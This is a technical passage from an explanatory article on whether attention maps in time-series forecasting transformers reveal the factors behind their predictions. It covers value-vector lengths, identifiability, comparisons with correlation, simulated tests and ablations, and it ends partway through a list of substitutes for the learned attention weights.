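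Large features also change the matrices faster. Each pair of tokens changes the product W_Q W_Kᵀ in proportion to the products of their features. For the query and A, the nuisance contributes 3 × 3 = 9 and the factor contributes 1 × (−1) = −1, so the nuisance entry changes nine times as much. It changes in whichever direction lowers the error, so training can also suppress a misleading nuisance quickly if relying on it raises the training error.

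In a small dataset, an irrelevant feature can look useful by chance. The correlation between two unrelated quantities typically differs from zero by about 1/√n in a sample of n independent series, which is 0.2 for 25 recordings and 0.02 for 2,500. Overlapping windows cut from one long recording reduce these chance correlations much less than the same number of independent recordings would.

The embedding, which turns raw readings into token vectors, also limits what attention can compare. A linear projection can extract only what the token contains in linear form. No linear combination of the readings measures how much a signal fluctuates within a patch, because fluctuation depends on their squares. An iTransformer token also lacks the channel's level, which rescaling has already removed. If the relevant factor is one of these, the first layer's attention can compare tokens only by what remains,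 which may be mostly nuisance variation.

The projections are more likely to isolate the factor when the nuisance varies independently of the target, the data contain many independent examples, and the embedding represents the factor clearly. The task must also require information from other tokens. If a token's own content is enough for the prediction, training has little effect on its attention weights.

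These arguments are based on how training works, and no published study appears to have varied the conditions one at a time and recorded which similarity a time-series transformer learned. The nearest evidence is in *Revisiting Attention for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Wu, 2024). Wu changed iTransformer to compare channels by the strengths of their frequencies instead of by learned embeddings and ordinary query and key projections. The mean squared error fell from 0.178 to 0.162 on electricity use by 321 clients, but rose from 0.428 to 0.477 on road traffic. Ordinary training had therefore not found the best similarity for forecasting on the electricity data. Wu also remarks that learning a space for comparing channels without restrictions places demands on the dataset's size and distribution, which fits the argument about small samples. But forecasting error does not show whether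 a head follows a nuisance or a factor.

### Small value vectors

The value matrix, which determines what a token passes on, is separate from the matrices that determine the score. In the worked example, suppose the value matrix passes on only the factor, so that A contributes −1 and B contributes 1. The head that compares unchanged tokens outputs 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 1 = −0.96. The head that compares factors outputs 0.12 × (−1) + 0.88 × 1 = 0.76. The first head's output has the wrong sign because the nuisance determined which token received the most weight.

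A value vector can also be so short that it adds little to the output even with a high weight. If A has a weight of 0.98 and a value vector of length 0.05, and B has a weight of 0.02 and a value vector of length 3, their weighted vectors have lengths of 0.049 and 0.06, so B contributes slightly more than A.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that short vectors can cancel large attention weights in BERT, a language model with 144 attention heads. They wrote a head's output as a sum of terms α f(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's vector after the value matrix and the head's output matrix are applied, and measured the length of each term. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to a marker that separates two passages of text. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that the marker's transformed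 vectors tend to be short where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the marker contributes little to the output. They interpret this as the way a head does almost nothing when it has no useful information to collect, since the softmax makes its weights sum to 1.

For ordinary words, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was only −0.06, and the lengths typically differed from their average by about 22%. A weight twice as large as another therefore often did mean a larger contribution. The weights were misleading mainly for a few special tokens that attracted a great deal of attention. Time series have no punctuation, but a flat patch, an idle channel or unmasked padding could play the same role. Plotting the length of α f(x) beside the weight is a check that takes little extra computation, because the model already computes the value vectors.

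A vector's length still only approximates its contribution. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, and later layers may not use the direction in which a vector points.

### Different weights with the same output

Even with ordinary value vectors, several sets of weights can give the same result. Take three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. A reader would conclude from the first set that the outer tokens matter most and from the second that the middle token does, although the rest of the network receives the same number.

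Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is a general property of long inputs. They call weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. With n tokens and value vectors of d_v components, a row of weights has n entries, but the output fixes at most d_v combinations of them, and the requirement that they add up to 1 fixes one more. The weights can therefore change in at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions without affecting the output. Since softmax weights are always positive, a small enough change in any of these directions gives another valid row.

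In time-series models, the result depends on the choice of tokens. Wu's configuration of PatchTST has heads with 8 components for most datasets, so a map of 42 patches would leave at least 33 free directions in each row. Wu's configuration of iTransformer has heads with at most 64 components, which leaves at least 797 free directions for the traffic dataset's 862 channels. For a weather dataset with 21 channels, the heads have more components than the map has tokens, so the weights are unique if the value vectors are linearly independent. That condition can fail when sensors duplicate each other. If two channels have the same value vector, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the output, however few tokens there are.

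*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues considered only the averaging of value vectors, not whether queries and keys could produce the alternative weights. A grid of scores computed from vectors with d components has a rank of at most d, which rules out many alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues suggested, but may still not be unique.

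The correction matters for the claim that the same trained head could have produced a different map, but less for interpretation, because an alternative map inserted by hand would still leave the output unchanged. Neither paper implies that attention weights are irrelevant to the prediction. In the three-token example, for instance, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give an output of 0.3 instead of 1.

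Brunner and colleagues also propose subtracting the part of each row that has no effect on the output, and call the rest effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4). The token with value 0 now correctly gets 0, since it adds nothing to the sum. But the weights add up to 0.6, so they are no longer shares of a whole, and in other cases some are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines an alternative that keeps the rows as proper distributions. In BERT, whose heads have 64 dimensions, raw and effective attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts get longer.

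### The residual path and earlier layers

The effect of a weight also depends on the size of the vector that the residual connection carries past the heads. If that vector has length 10 and the heads together add a vector of length 1, even completely rearranging the weights may change the token only slightly. In the worked example, the carried vector and the added vector are similar in size. The query's own factor is 1, so if the output matrix adds the head's result directly to it, comparing unchanged tokens gives 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, which almost erases the query's own information about the target, and comparing factors gives 1 + 0.76 = 1.76. The map would show the same weight of 0.98 whether the effect on the token was large or small.

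Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly BERT's layers mix tokens. They calculated how sensitive each token's vector was to each input word, and converted the sensitivities to shares that add up to 100%. The word at the token's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. Attention rollout multiplies the maps of successive layers in an attempt to account for this mixing.

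A token's position remains informative despite this mixing. After the last layer, the word at a token's own position was still the largest contributor for 70% of tokens, and a linear transformation could identify the original word for 93%. Time-series transformers are often much shallower (three layers in Wu's version of PatchTST and two to four in iTransformer), so their tokens may retain more of their original content. But in BERT, the original word's median share had already dropped below a third after one layer.

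## Attention maps compared with correlation and periodicity

Training can produce many different similarities, so developers of forecasting models often compare the trained attention map with a familiar property of the data, mostly the correlations between channels or the length of a known cycle. They usually make this comparison by eye.

### Correlations of the past and of the future

The iTransformer paper compares attention scores with correlations between channels, using data recorded every ten minutes at 137 solar plants. The model turns each channel's history, here 96 steps or 16 hours, into one token. The paper sets the attention scores from the first and last layers, taken before the softmax, beside two matrices of Pearson correlations between plants, one for the hours the model read and one for the hours it had to predict. The first layer's scores looked like the past correlations,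 and the last layer's looked more like the future ones. The paper shows one example in the main text and three randomly chosen ones in an appendix. It reports no number for the agreement, which could be calculated over the 9,316 pairs of plants.

The resemblance in the first layer is not surprising, because iTransformer rescales each channel to mean zero and unit standard deviation, and the dot product of two such series of T steps is exactly T times their correlation. For example, the series from two plants with a correlation of 0.9 over 96 steps have a dot product of 86.4. If the embedding and the query and key matrices together left dot products unchanged, the unscaled attention scores would be the correlation matrix multiplied by 96. Training does not have to produce this solution, but it is simple and easy to reach.

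The likeness in the last layer is more interesting because the model has not seen the future. However, a single output step turns the final tokens into forecasts, so tokens in the last layer probably already contain much of the forecast. Two plants with similar forecasts would then have similar tokens, which could give them a high attention score. In that case, the map would reflect forecasts the model had already largely formed, and would not show which plants it used to form them. Comparing the scores with correlations of the predicted series, as well as those of the actual future series, would help test this explanation.

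Yang, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *VCformer*, repeated the comparison with a different attention mechanism and reached the same conclusion. They again compared the first and last layers with past and future correlations. Their evidence is one randomly selected example from a dataset of eight daily exchange rates, with a red box around the part of the matrices where the likeness is visible. They too reported no measure of agreement.

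VCformer computes its scores from correlations in the first place. It shifts the key vector by τ places, multiplies it by the query component by component, and adds up the products. It repeats this for every shift from 1 to T and combines the results with learned weights:

score(i, j) = Σ_τ λ_τ R_ij(τ)

where R_ij(τ) is the sum for shift τ. The purpose is to detect delayed relationships, such as a traffic jam that reaches one sensor some minutes after another. (Yang and colleagues describe the shift as a shift in time, although the embedding has by then turned each channel's readings into learned features whose order need not follow the clock.) The Pearson correlations in their figure compare the channels at the same moment, with no delay. If VCformer had found important delayed links, its map should differ from that matrix, so the chosen check favours a map in which the new mechanism has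 made little difference.

Both groups describe a shift from past to future as the layers get deeper, but they plotted only the first and last layers. The iTransformer models had two to four layers, and a two-layer model has no layers in between. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations in LLM In-Context* (2026) makes a similar observation about attention graphs in language models that read sequences of numbers. In the first layer, the graphs look broadly alike for all inputs and mostly separate numbers from the separators between them. In layer 12, simple periodic sequences and chaotic ones give clearly different graphs. The paper is more careful than the two groups and warns that these two layers do not imply the same progression in all early and middle layers.

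### Two independent series with a yearly cycle

A correlation matrix is also a weak standard, because two channels can be highly correlated without any connection between them. Take the daily electricity use of air conditioners in a Spanish town and the daily number of visitors to a Canadian lake. Suppose that each follows a yearly wave that rises 10 units above its average in summer and falls 10 below it in winter. Each also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3, and these variations are independent. A wave of height A has a variance of A²/2, so the expected correlation over a full year is

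(A²/2) / (A²/2 + σ²) = 50 / (50 + 9) ≈ 0.85

The result depends heavily on which days the calculation covers:

| Days compared | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| A full year | 0.85 |
| 96 days around the steepest rise in spring | 0.69 |
| The next 96 days, around midsummer | 0.11 |
| A full year, after subtracting the yearly wave | 0 |
| A full year, with the lake moved to the southern hemisphere | −0.85 |

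In spring both series climb, and this shared trend dominates. Around midsummer the wave is nearly flat, so the independent variation dominates. A forecaster who reads the first 96 days and predicts the next 96 would see the correlation fall from 0.69 to 0.11, although the town and the lake are unrelated in both periods. The iTransformer comparison relies on this kind of difference between past and future correlations. Its developers attribute the difference in the solar data to the alternation of day and night, which all 137 plants share. A model that has learned the time of day could therefore reproduce the change without learning anything about particular pairs of plants.

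Trends cause the same problem in exchange rates, which behave much like random walks, where each step adds an independent random change. The correlation between two long, unrelated random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so strong positive and negative values are common. A correlation matrix of eight currencies over 96 days covers 28 pairs, and several will usually show strong correlations by chance.

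The comparison is therefore circular as a test of explanation. A close match between a map and the correlation matrix shows that the map repeats the matrix, which anyone can compute from the raw data without training a model. A mismatch counts against the map, even though the model may have learned a delayed or conditional relationship that correlation misses. Agreement supports the claim that two inputs look alike, but it doesn't show whether they share a relevant factor or whether the model uses one to predict the other. Even in the example of the town and the lake, the model might use both, because two noisy copies of a yearly wave show the time of year more precisely than one.

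Correlation can still improve forecasts. *Dataset-Driven Channel Masks in Transformers for Multivariate Time Series* (2024) computes a correlation matrix from the whole training period and supplies it to the attention mechanism. On ETTh1, a dataset of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, this lowered iTransformer's average squared error from 0.457 to 0.444. The error fell by 0.5% for 96-hour forecasts and by about 6% for 720-hour forecasts. This suggests that iTransformer's own attention had not already recovered everything useful in those long-run correlations. A resemblance between the attention map and the correlation matrix would be even weaker evidence in the modified model than in the original, because the modified model's attention mechanism is given the matrix.

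### Blocks of channels

The iTransformer paper also looks for groups of channels. It uses server loads from the payment service Alipay, where each channel records one service interface and several interfaces belong to the same application. With the channels sorted by application, the attention map for one randomly chosen example was clearly divided into blocks that matched the applications. This check is better than a comparison with correlation alone, since the application labels come from outside the model. But interfaces of one application also have similar load curves, as the paper notes, so the labels and the correlations largely coincide.

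Some of the block pattern would appear without any training. Nearly identical tokens have nearly identical rows and columns in the attention map, whatever the query and key matrices contain. If each application's channels are alike and the channels are sorted by application, even random matrices produce a map of uniform tiles with sharp borders. Training can change which tiles are bright, so it would be more informative to compare the trained map with one from an untrained copy of the model. The developers did not include this comparison.

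Omranpour, Rabbany and Rabusseau (2024), in *Higher Order Transformers With Kronecker-Structured Attention*, found clusters too, in a model called HOT. They trained it on the hourly electricity use of 321 clients and averaged the attention weights of each head and layer over one batch of test samples. The average is more reliable than a single example because a pattern that occurs in only one window fades. They interpreted the clusters as groups of strongly dependent clients, but did not compute correlations between the clients or compare the clusters with any known grouping.

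HOT's design makes that reading doubtful, at least for the first layer. To compute attention between channels, the model first sums each channel's patch vectors over time, which discards their order. For example, one client might use power only by day and another the same amount only by night. If their patches have the same shapes in a different order, the sums are identical and the first layer cannot distinguish the two clients, even though their correlation is −1. A cluster in this map may therefore contain clients with similar kinds of patches, whether or not they use power at the same time.

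### Diagonals at the length of the period

Omranpour and colleagues also plotted attention between time steps, again averaged over the batch. Many heads had bright lines parallel to the main diagonal, which means each patch attends to patches a fixed distance away. They interpret that distance as the length of a period the model has learned. This is plausible because electricity use has a strong daily cycle, but they did not check it by calculating the period of the data. A standard autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with a delayed copy of itself, would have given that period directly.

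The model's position encoding is another possible explanation. HOT uses rotary encoding for time, which rotates pairs of components in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and key then depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them. If the content hardly varies, only the distance matters, and the map consists of diagonals. In the standard form of this encoding, the fastest pair rotates by one radian per token, so it completes a circle about every 6.3 (2π) tokens. Omranpour and colleagues tried patches of two and four hours. With four-hour patches, 6.3 tokens cover about 25 hours, and a day is exactly six tokens. A head that relied on this pair could draw diagonals roughly a day apart even if the data had no daily cycle, and a reader could easily mistake them for a real cycle in a map of 24 × 24 cells.

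The averaging also favours diagonals. If the windows in a batch start at different hours, a pattern tied to a particular hour, such as the evening peak, moves from map to map and blurs, while one tied to a fixed distance between patches stays in place. Window length also limits which cycles can appear. HOT's input window was 96 hours long, so no two patches in its map are a week apart, and a weekly cycle cannot appear as a diagonal however important it is for the forecast.

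A researcher could test which explanation is right by giving the trained model artificial series with a cycle of, say, 16 hours. Diagonals that come from the content should move to the new distance, while those that come from the encoding should stay where they were.

### Vertical stripes

In a map with vertical stripes, nearly all tokens attend to the same few. Omranpour and colleagues found such stripes in the attention between channels and concluded that the clients that receive this attention strongly influence the others and are important for the prediction. *Double-Path Adaptive-correlation Spatial-Temporal Inverted Transformer for Stock Time Series Forecasting* (2024) similarly interprets a final-layer map from a share-price model as showing that certain "leading nodes" influence all the others.

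The 2025 paper on Dynamic Relational Priming, a modified form of attention, treated a similar pattern as a weakness. It pointed out that standard attention fixed on one channel, and proposed its method as a remedy. Papers can therefore interpret a stripe as either a discovery about the data or a defect of the model, and the map alone does not show which is correct.

If a map consisted only of vertical stripes, all its rows would be identical. Each client would draw on the same clients in the same proportions, whatever its own history. For 321 clients, the map's 103,041 cells would repeat one list of 321 weights and contain no information about particular pairs. A channel can also get a high weight because its key vector is long, and it may contribute little if its value vector is short. Omranpour and colleagues report neither length and did not test whether removing a striped channel made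 the forecasts worse.

Some of HOT's later attention maps between time steps also concentrate on the beginning or the end of the window. The end makes sense for a forecaster, since it contains the latest readings. It is less clear why the oldest readings, from four days earlier, should matter so much. An attention head must assign its weight somewhere even when no position holds useful information. Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators in BERT receive such weight, and the first patch may play the same role here.

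### Single cells

*PSformer* interprets single cells of example maps as turning points or reversals in the series, but the model's layout makes it hard to tie a cell to one event. Each row of the map stands for one channel and one position within a patch. With 512 steps cut into 32 patches of 16, the row for the first position contains steps 1, 17, 33 and so on up to 497. A cell therefore compares 32 readings from one channel with 32 from another, spread over the entire window. A high score may come from a sharp turn at one moment or from any of the other readings.

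PSformer also uses one shared block to produce queries, keys and values, so the three are identical. The scores before the softmax are therefore symmetric and measure how closely two rows agree after the same transformation. The strong attention between channels that move in opposite directions cannot come from a learned key projection that reverses the signs of the query projection. Either the non-linear part of the block maps the opposite movements to similar outputs, or the rows agree in readings where the channels do not move in opposite directions.

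### Attention between genes

None of these papers quantifies the agreement between attention and correlation, or checks whether attention finds real connections that correlation misses. A 2026 evaluation looked for such connections in single-cell foundation models, which are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. The tokens are genes, and biologists have hoped to read the attention between them as a network of regulation, in which one gene switches another on or off. The simpler alternative is co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active in the same cells. Co-expressed genes need not regulate each other. A third gene may control both, or both may belong to the normal activity of one type of cell, much as the season drives both air conditioning and visits to the lake.

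The evaluation found that attention follows co-expression and adds no unique signal about regulation. Co-expression is the essential baseline because it needs no neural network. If attention picks out true regulatory pairs only to the extent that co-expression does, then co-expression accounts for its success. A second useful baseline scores each gene by itself, for example by its average activity. It can expose a map that seems to identify relationships but mainly ranks individual genes, which is the same problem as the vertical stripes.

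Genes are more like the channels of iTransformer or VCformer than like time steps. They have no order in time, and the cells in such a dataset are separate samples rather than successive moments, so these models have no counterpart to a daily cycle or a delay. A finding about genes does not automatically carry over to electricity or exchange rates, but researchers can apply the same procedure there. They could calculate the agreement over every pair of channels and many test windows, then test whether attention identifies real connections that correlation misses. That test requires data in which the connections are already known.

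## Tests on data whose true structure is known

In recorded data, inputs that share a factor often also look alike, and the factor itself is rarely known. In a simulation, the researcher writes the equations, so they decide which inputs share a factor and how strongly it shows in the raw values. The pump-house example could be simulated as

casing = 3n + f

wall = 3n + g

vibration = 3m + f

where n is the daily cycle, f is wear, and g and m are unrelated influences, all independent with a variance of 1. The casing and wall readings have a correlation of 0.9 but share only the daily cycle. The casing and vibration readings have a correlation of 0.1 but share the wear. If the coefficients 3 and 1 trade places, so do the two correlations, while the shared factors stay the same. Attention that follows resemblance should change between the two versions, and attention that follows wear should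 not.

Recorded data cannot show whether an attention head carries information relevant to the label, even when researchers intervene in the model. Munasinghe and Wickramanayake, in *Unveiling Signal Property Usage in Transformers for Time Series Classification*, trained a decoder to reconstruct the input from a classifier's internal state, then masked one attention head at a time. If a property such as trend or frequency dropped by more than 20% in the reconstruction, they attributed the property to that head. The Gated Transformer Network had the largest and most uniform drops of the four models they tested. But the true link between these properties and the class labels is unknown, so a head may carry a trend that is irrelevant to the label.

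### A state machine behind a sine wave

Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, built a series in which each event depends on the one before it. The series is the sum of a sine wave that repeats every 100 steps, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.025, and a triangular bump that lasts 10 steps and recurs every 80. A state machine, a rule for moving between a few numbered states, controls the bumps. Each bump's height is half the value of its state, and the next state depends only on the current one. The state after state 0 is partly random, but states 2 and 3 can be predicted with certainty.

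Liang and colleagues trained PatchTST to forecast 96 steps from a history of 336. With patches of 16 steps and no overlap, the history becomes 21 tokens, 4 or 5 of which contain an event. They expected a working model to concentrate its attention on the last one or two event patches, because the latest event determines the next.

Event patches and other patches had nearly identical distributions of attention weights in all three layers. Liang and colleagues show this with histograms but give no score. At chance level, with attention spread equally, each patch would get a weight of 1/21, or 0.048, and the event patches together would get 19% to 24% of the attention. A suitable score is the probability that a random event patch gets more weight than a random other patch, which is 0.5 at chance or when the two distributions are identical.

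The forecasts were also poor. Over 51,200 samples, the model occasionally got state 2 wrong and often got state 3 wrong. State 3 has a value of 2, but the model often forecast values close to 1 and sometimes around 1.75.

The attention plots come from a simplified model with a single head, because Liang and colleagues found maps from many heads too complex to read. A version with 16 heads performed about the same and made the same mistake, and most of its heads spread their attention almost evenly. Liang and colleagues also added eight tokens to represent the forecast. The standard PatchTST lacks these tokens because its last layer computes the forecast from all the patches at once, so its map has no row for a future event. They report that maps from the original and modified designs agreed.

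Attention weight on a patch without an event may be appropriate, because the model also has to continue the sine wave and every patch helps with that. The evenly spread attention suggests a fault in the model mainly because its event forecasts were also wrong.

### Attention, embedding or training

In the example that Liang and colleagues plot, the latest event receives almost no attention, and the model forecasts a value of 1 for the next event instead of 2. They treat the low weight as the cause of the error. However, the latest event is in state 2, which has a value of 0, so it produces no bump. Its patch contains only the sine wave and noise, like any patch between events. The model can recognise the event only by inferring from the earlier bumps that one was due.

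A shortcut that doesn't use attention may explain why state 3 was the hardest to forecast. Events are 80 steps apart, which is exactly five patches, so each one falls at the same place within its patch. When the last bump is visible, the feed-forward network can turn its height into a prediction for the next, and PatchTST's last layer, which has separate weights for each patch position, can put that prediction in the right place. After a bump of zero height, this shortcut fails and the model needs information from other patches, which attention could supply. The forecast of 1 suggests that the model had information about when the next event was due but not which event it would be.

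Liang and colleagues blame the embedding, arguing that a linear layer cannot turn raw readings into a space where attention can compare meanings such as "event" and "no event". In PatchTST, though, the layer maps 16 readings to 128 numbers, which is enough to preserve all of them. Freezing the layer at its random starting values barely changed the error on real datasets (0.371 against 0.372 on road traffic, for example). But a linear layer cannot by itself mark a flat stretch as a missing bump, so a later layer has to do so.

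A better embedding may not solve the problem either. When Liang and colleagues used non-linear embeddings on weather data, attention remained just as replaceable, and they conclude that the problem has deeper causes. They did not repeat the state-machine experiment with those embeddings.

Training is another possible cause. Forecasting a value of 1 instead of 2 makes the bump too low by 0.5 at its peak, which adds about 0.010 to the mean squared error over an 80-step cycle. This is 2% of the sine wave's variance, so the events have little effect on the loss early in training. But it is about 17 times the variance of the noise, so a model that had already learned the sine wave could still improve a good deal by learning the events.

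Three further runs could separate the possible explanations for the failure. If the model succeeds when each patch is labelled with its state, the original problem was recognising events. If it succeeds when the loss is computed only on event steps, the original training objective gave events too little weight. Replacing the zero value with a visible height would show how much of the failure comes from the bump being invisible. Without these runs, the experiment shows only that one trained PatchTST missed a known dependency and that its even attention was consistent with the miss.

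### A hidden factor with known curvature

Snellman (2026), in *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network*, reports a more favourable result for attention. His model estimates a single hidden quantity, such as the state of the economy, from several observed series. He tested it on simulated data in which five variables depend on one factor x. In one of the simulations, variable i follows

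yᵢ = μᵢ + βᵢ · c · sign(x) · |x/c|^γᵢ + noise

The exponent γᵢ sets the curvature. A variable with an exponent above 1 responds weakly when the factor is near zero and strongly when it is far away, and one with an exponent below 1 does the opposite. The slope of the curve, leaving out βᵢ, is γᵢ|x/c|^(γᵢ−1). For Snellman's exponents this gives:

| Variable | Exponent | Slope at x = 0.1c | Slope at x = 4c |
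|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.55 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 0.58 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.53 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 0.49 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 1.50 | 0.36 |

Variables 2 and 4 are therefore the most informative when the factor is far from zero. In the stretch of test data that Snellman plots, attention to these two variables rises together. He suggests their similar curvature is the likely reason.

The model is designed to make its attention easier to interpret. Each token is one variable at one time step, so five variables over nine steps give 45 tokens. The query comes from the factor estimate and the keys and values come from the data, so each row of the attention map shows directly which inputs enter the estimate. The model then has to forecast the five variables from the estimated factor, because no residual connection carries the raw data past it. Each stage has only one layer, and the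 whole model has about 26,000 parameters.

The training also guides the model towards a sensible factor. The estimate starts as the plain average of the five variables. During training, 40% of the loss measures forecasting error and 60% measures how far the estimate is from that of a Kalman filter, a standard method that assumes linear relationships. A transformer trained only to forecast gets much less guidance towards the hidden factor.

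Snellman judged the joint rise by eye on one simulated dataset and gave no score. Four of the ten possible pairs of the five variables have similar exponents (2 and 4, and any two of 1, 3 and 5), so a pair picked at random would fit the explanation 40% of the time. The attention shares also add up to 1, so when some variables gain attention, others must lose it. The simulation records the true factor, so a stronger test could correlate the attention to variables 2 and 4 with the factor's distance from zero over all 1,000 test periods.

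Even a high correlation could be explained by similarity between the curves. Variables 2 and 4 are almost the same function of the same factor, so they have similar curves as well as the same role. All five variables depend on that factor, and the simulation includes no variable that has a similar curve but doesn't depend on it.

The estimated factor was not very accurate either. On the plotted dataset, it explained 60% of the true factor's variation, compared with 63% for the plain average and 87% for a filter given the true equations. Snellman also found that the attention and feed-forward steps did not dramatically change the shape of the initial estimate. The attention map therefore describes a fairly small adjustment, which did not improve on the plain average in this case.

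Another of Snellman's simulations switches between periods of growth and downturn. Around one such switch, attention moves to the most recent readings, and variable 1 goes from unimportant to most important. He interprets this as a sign that attention can detect a change of regime. But the coefficients differ by only about 3% between regimes, so variable 1 relates to the factor in nearly the same way in both. Variable 1's exponent is below 1, so the variable may have become more useful because the factor moved closer to zero.

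Snellman also trained a version only to imitate the Kalman filter, whose coefficients stay constant over time. Its attention to the variables still changed over time, in a pattern somewhat similar to the ordinary version's. A change in attention is therefore weak evidence that a variable's role has changed. Snellman warns that the weights do not show the sign or size of an effect, and that attention is only one of several steps that produce the estimate.

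### Copying what followed a similar segment

A model can forecast by finding an earlier stretch of the series that resembles the most recent readings and copying what came next, in which case resemblance directly determines the prediction. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) turns this strategy into a simple algorithm that takes the last D readings, finds the earlier run of D readings with the smallest Euclidean distance to them, and repeats what followed that run.

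The copying algorithm was tested against six time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained on many different series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. The test covered 135 simulated chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. Given 512 past readings, the algorithm had lower errors than all six models. On real heart recordings, its mean absolute error was 0.62, compared with 0.68 for the best model.

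Copying works on these systems because when several readings match an earlier stretch, the system is usually in nearly the same hidden state as it was then. That state determines what happens next, so the two stretches continue alike, at least for a while. Longer histories contain closer matches. If the system's states fill a two-dimensional surface, a history four times as long halves the expected distance to the best match.

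Zhang and Gilpin observed that one of the models, Chronos, often forecasts by copying from the history. They based this on its forecasts, which resemble earlier stretches of the series, and not on its attention weights. Chronos beat the copying algorithm on short histories, so it must have other strategies too.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, a type of attention head found in language models. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next word. The bright cell in the attention map is therefore on the earlier B, not on the earlier A that matches the current word. If a time-series model has such a head, the attended patch may look nothing like the current one, even though it was selected because the patch before it does. A comparison of attention with distance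 would miss this resemblance unless it also checked the patch before the attended one.

### When the similar segment is misleading

In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) plotted the cross-attention of Chronos while it copied from the history. Cross-attention here means the weights that the part of the model producing the forecast gives to positions in the history. For a plain sine wave, the weights clustered at the matching position in every earlier period, and the forecast was almost indistinguishable from the true values.

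In the next test, the wave's swings grew towards the middle of the history and shrank again towards the end. The last swings were the same height as some near the beginning, which were followed by larger swings. Chronos attended to those early swings and forecast growing swings, but the true swings kept shrinking. Chronos-Bolt, a related model that represents the readings differently, attended mostly to the recent past and forecast fairly accurately.

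Yu and colleagues also tested a wave that only shrinks, which removed the misleading early part. Chronos then attended to the recent past and predicted the trend correctly. This comparison is more informative than a heat map alone because removing the early part changed both the attention and the forecast. However, it does not isolate the effect of the attention weights, because the rest of the history changed too. Each condition is also a single example without a score. If a history is half growth and half decline, equal attention to all time steps would put 50% of the weight on the growing half, so 50% could serve as the chance level.

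Another pair of their examples uses a slow wave and a fast wave added together:

sin(8t) + sin(117t)

sin(8t) + sin(128t)

Chronos-Bolt, with patches of 16 steps, lost the fast wave in the first series but forecast the second much better. Yu and colleagues argue that attention mainly follows the slow wave, so it links patches at the same point in the slow cycle and mixes their contents. The arithmetic is consistent with this explanation. In the second series, the fast wave completes exactly 16 cycles for each slow one, so patches at the same point in the slow cycle are also at the same point in the fast one. In the first series, the fast wave completes 14.625 cycles for each slow one, so it is at a different point in each linked patch. Averaging such patches equally over eight successive slow cycles would cancel the fast wave completely.

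The incentive to attend to the slow wave is the same in both series, but the second is the only one where the lookalikes also share the fast wave. This attention is therefore harmless in the second series but damaging in the first.

Attention to similar patches can also protect a forecast from interference by other patterns. Yu and colleagues placed stretches of slow and fast waves one after another. With 16-step patches as tokens, slow-wave patches rarely attended to fast-wave ones, and the forecast of the slow wave showed little of the fast wave. Much more attention crossed between the two when each token was a single step, and the fast wave then appeared in the forecast.

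### A direct test with two rivals

A direct test would make the model choose between a past segment that looks like the current one and a past segment that shares the relevant factor. Suppose each series contains two past episodes and a current one. Each episode has a large background shape, a small mark that comes either early or late, and an outcome, which is a rise or a fall. One past episode has the same background as the current one but a mark at the opposite time, while the other has a mark at the same time but a different background. The model has to forecast the current outcome.

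The mark determines the outcome, but the rule changes at random from series to series, so an early mark may mean a rise in one series and a fall in another. The model cannot memorise the rule and has to look up the past episode with the same mark. Copying from the lookalike always gives the wrong answer, and guessing is right half the time. The order of the past episodes should also be random, so that the model cannot find the right one by its position.

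The attention score would be the share of test series in which the episode with the same mark receives more weight than the lookalike. Each episode's weight would include the weight on its outcome, because the model may have something like an induction head, which would attend to the outcome rather than the episode itself. Chance is 50%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 series. Scoring an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the score comes from the architecture. Making the background larger or smaller would show how strong a resemblance has to be before it draws attention away from the mark.

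The researcher could test whether the model uses the episode it attends to by reversing the outcome of one past episode and leaving everything else unchanged. If the forecast reverses only when the episode with the same mark changes, the model relies on that episode, regardless of which one gets more attention in the map.

Yu and colleagues' growing and shrinking wave comes close to this design, because it contains a lookalike with the opposite trend and a comparison without the lookalike. However, it has no rival segment with the right trend and no score over many series. Liang and colleagues' state machine has a known dependency but no pair of rivals. In Snellman's simulation, every variable shares the factor.

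## What happens to accuracy when attention is replaced

A researcher can replace a forecasting model's learned attention weights with other weights and measure whether the forecasts get worse, even without knowing the true factors behind the series. Liang and colleagues did this on standard forecasting datasets, in the same paper as their state-machine experiment. They concluded that time-series transformers often degenerate into multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks without attention.

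### Four substitutes for the learned weights

Liang and colleagues trained PatchTST and iTransformer with four substitutes for the attention map:

- Zero attention sets every weight to 0. The heads add nothing to a token, the residual connection carries it past them, and only the feed-forward network still processes it.
- Identity attention gives each token a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on all others. Tokens still cannot exchange information, but the value and output matrices keep working, so the model loses fewer parameters.
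- Uniform attention gives each of T tokens a weight of 1/T. Every token receives the same average of all value vectors, whatever the series contains.
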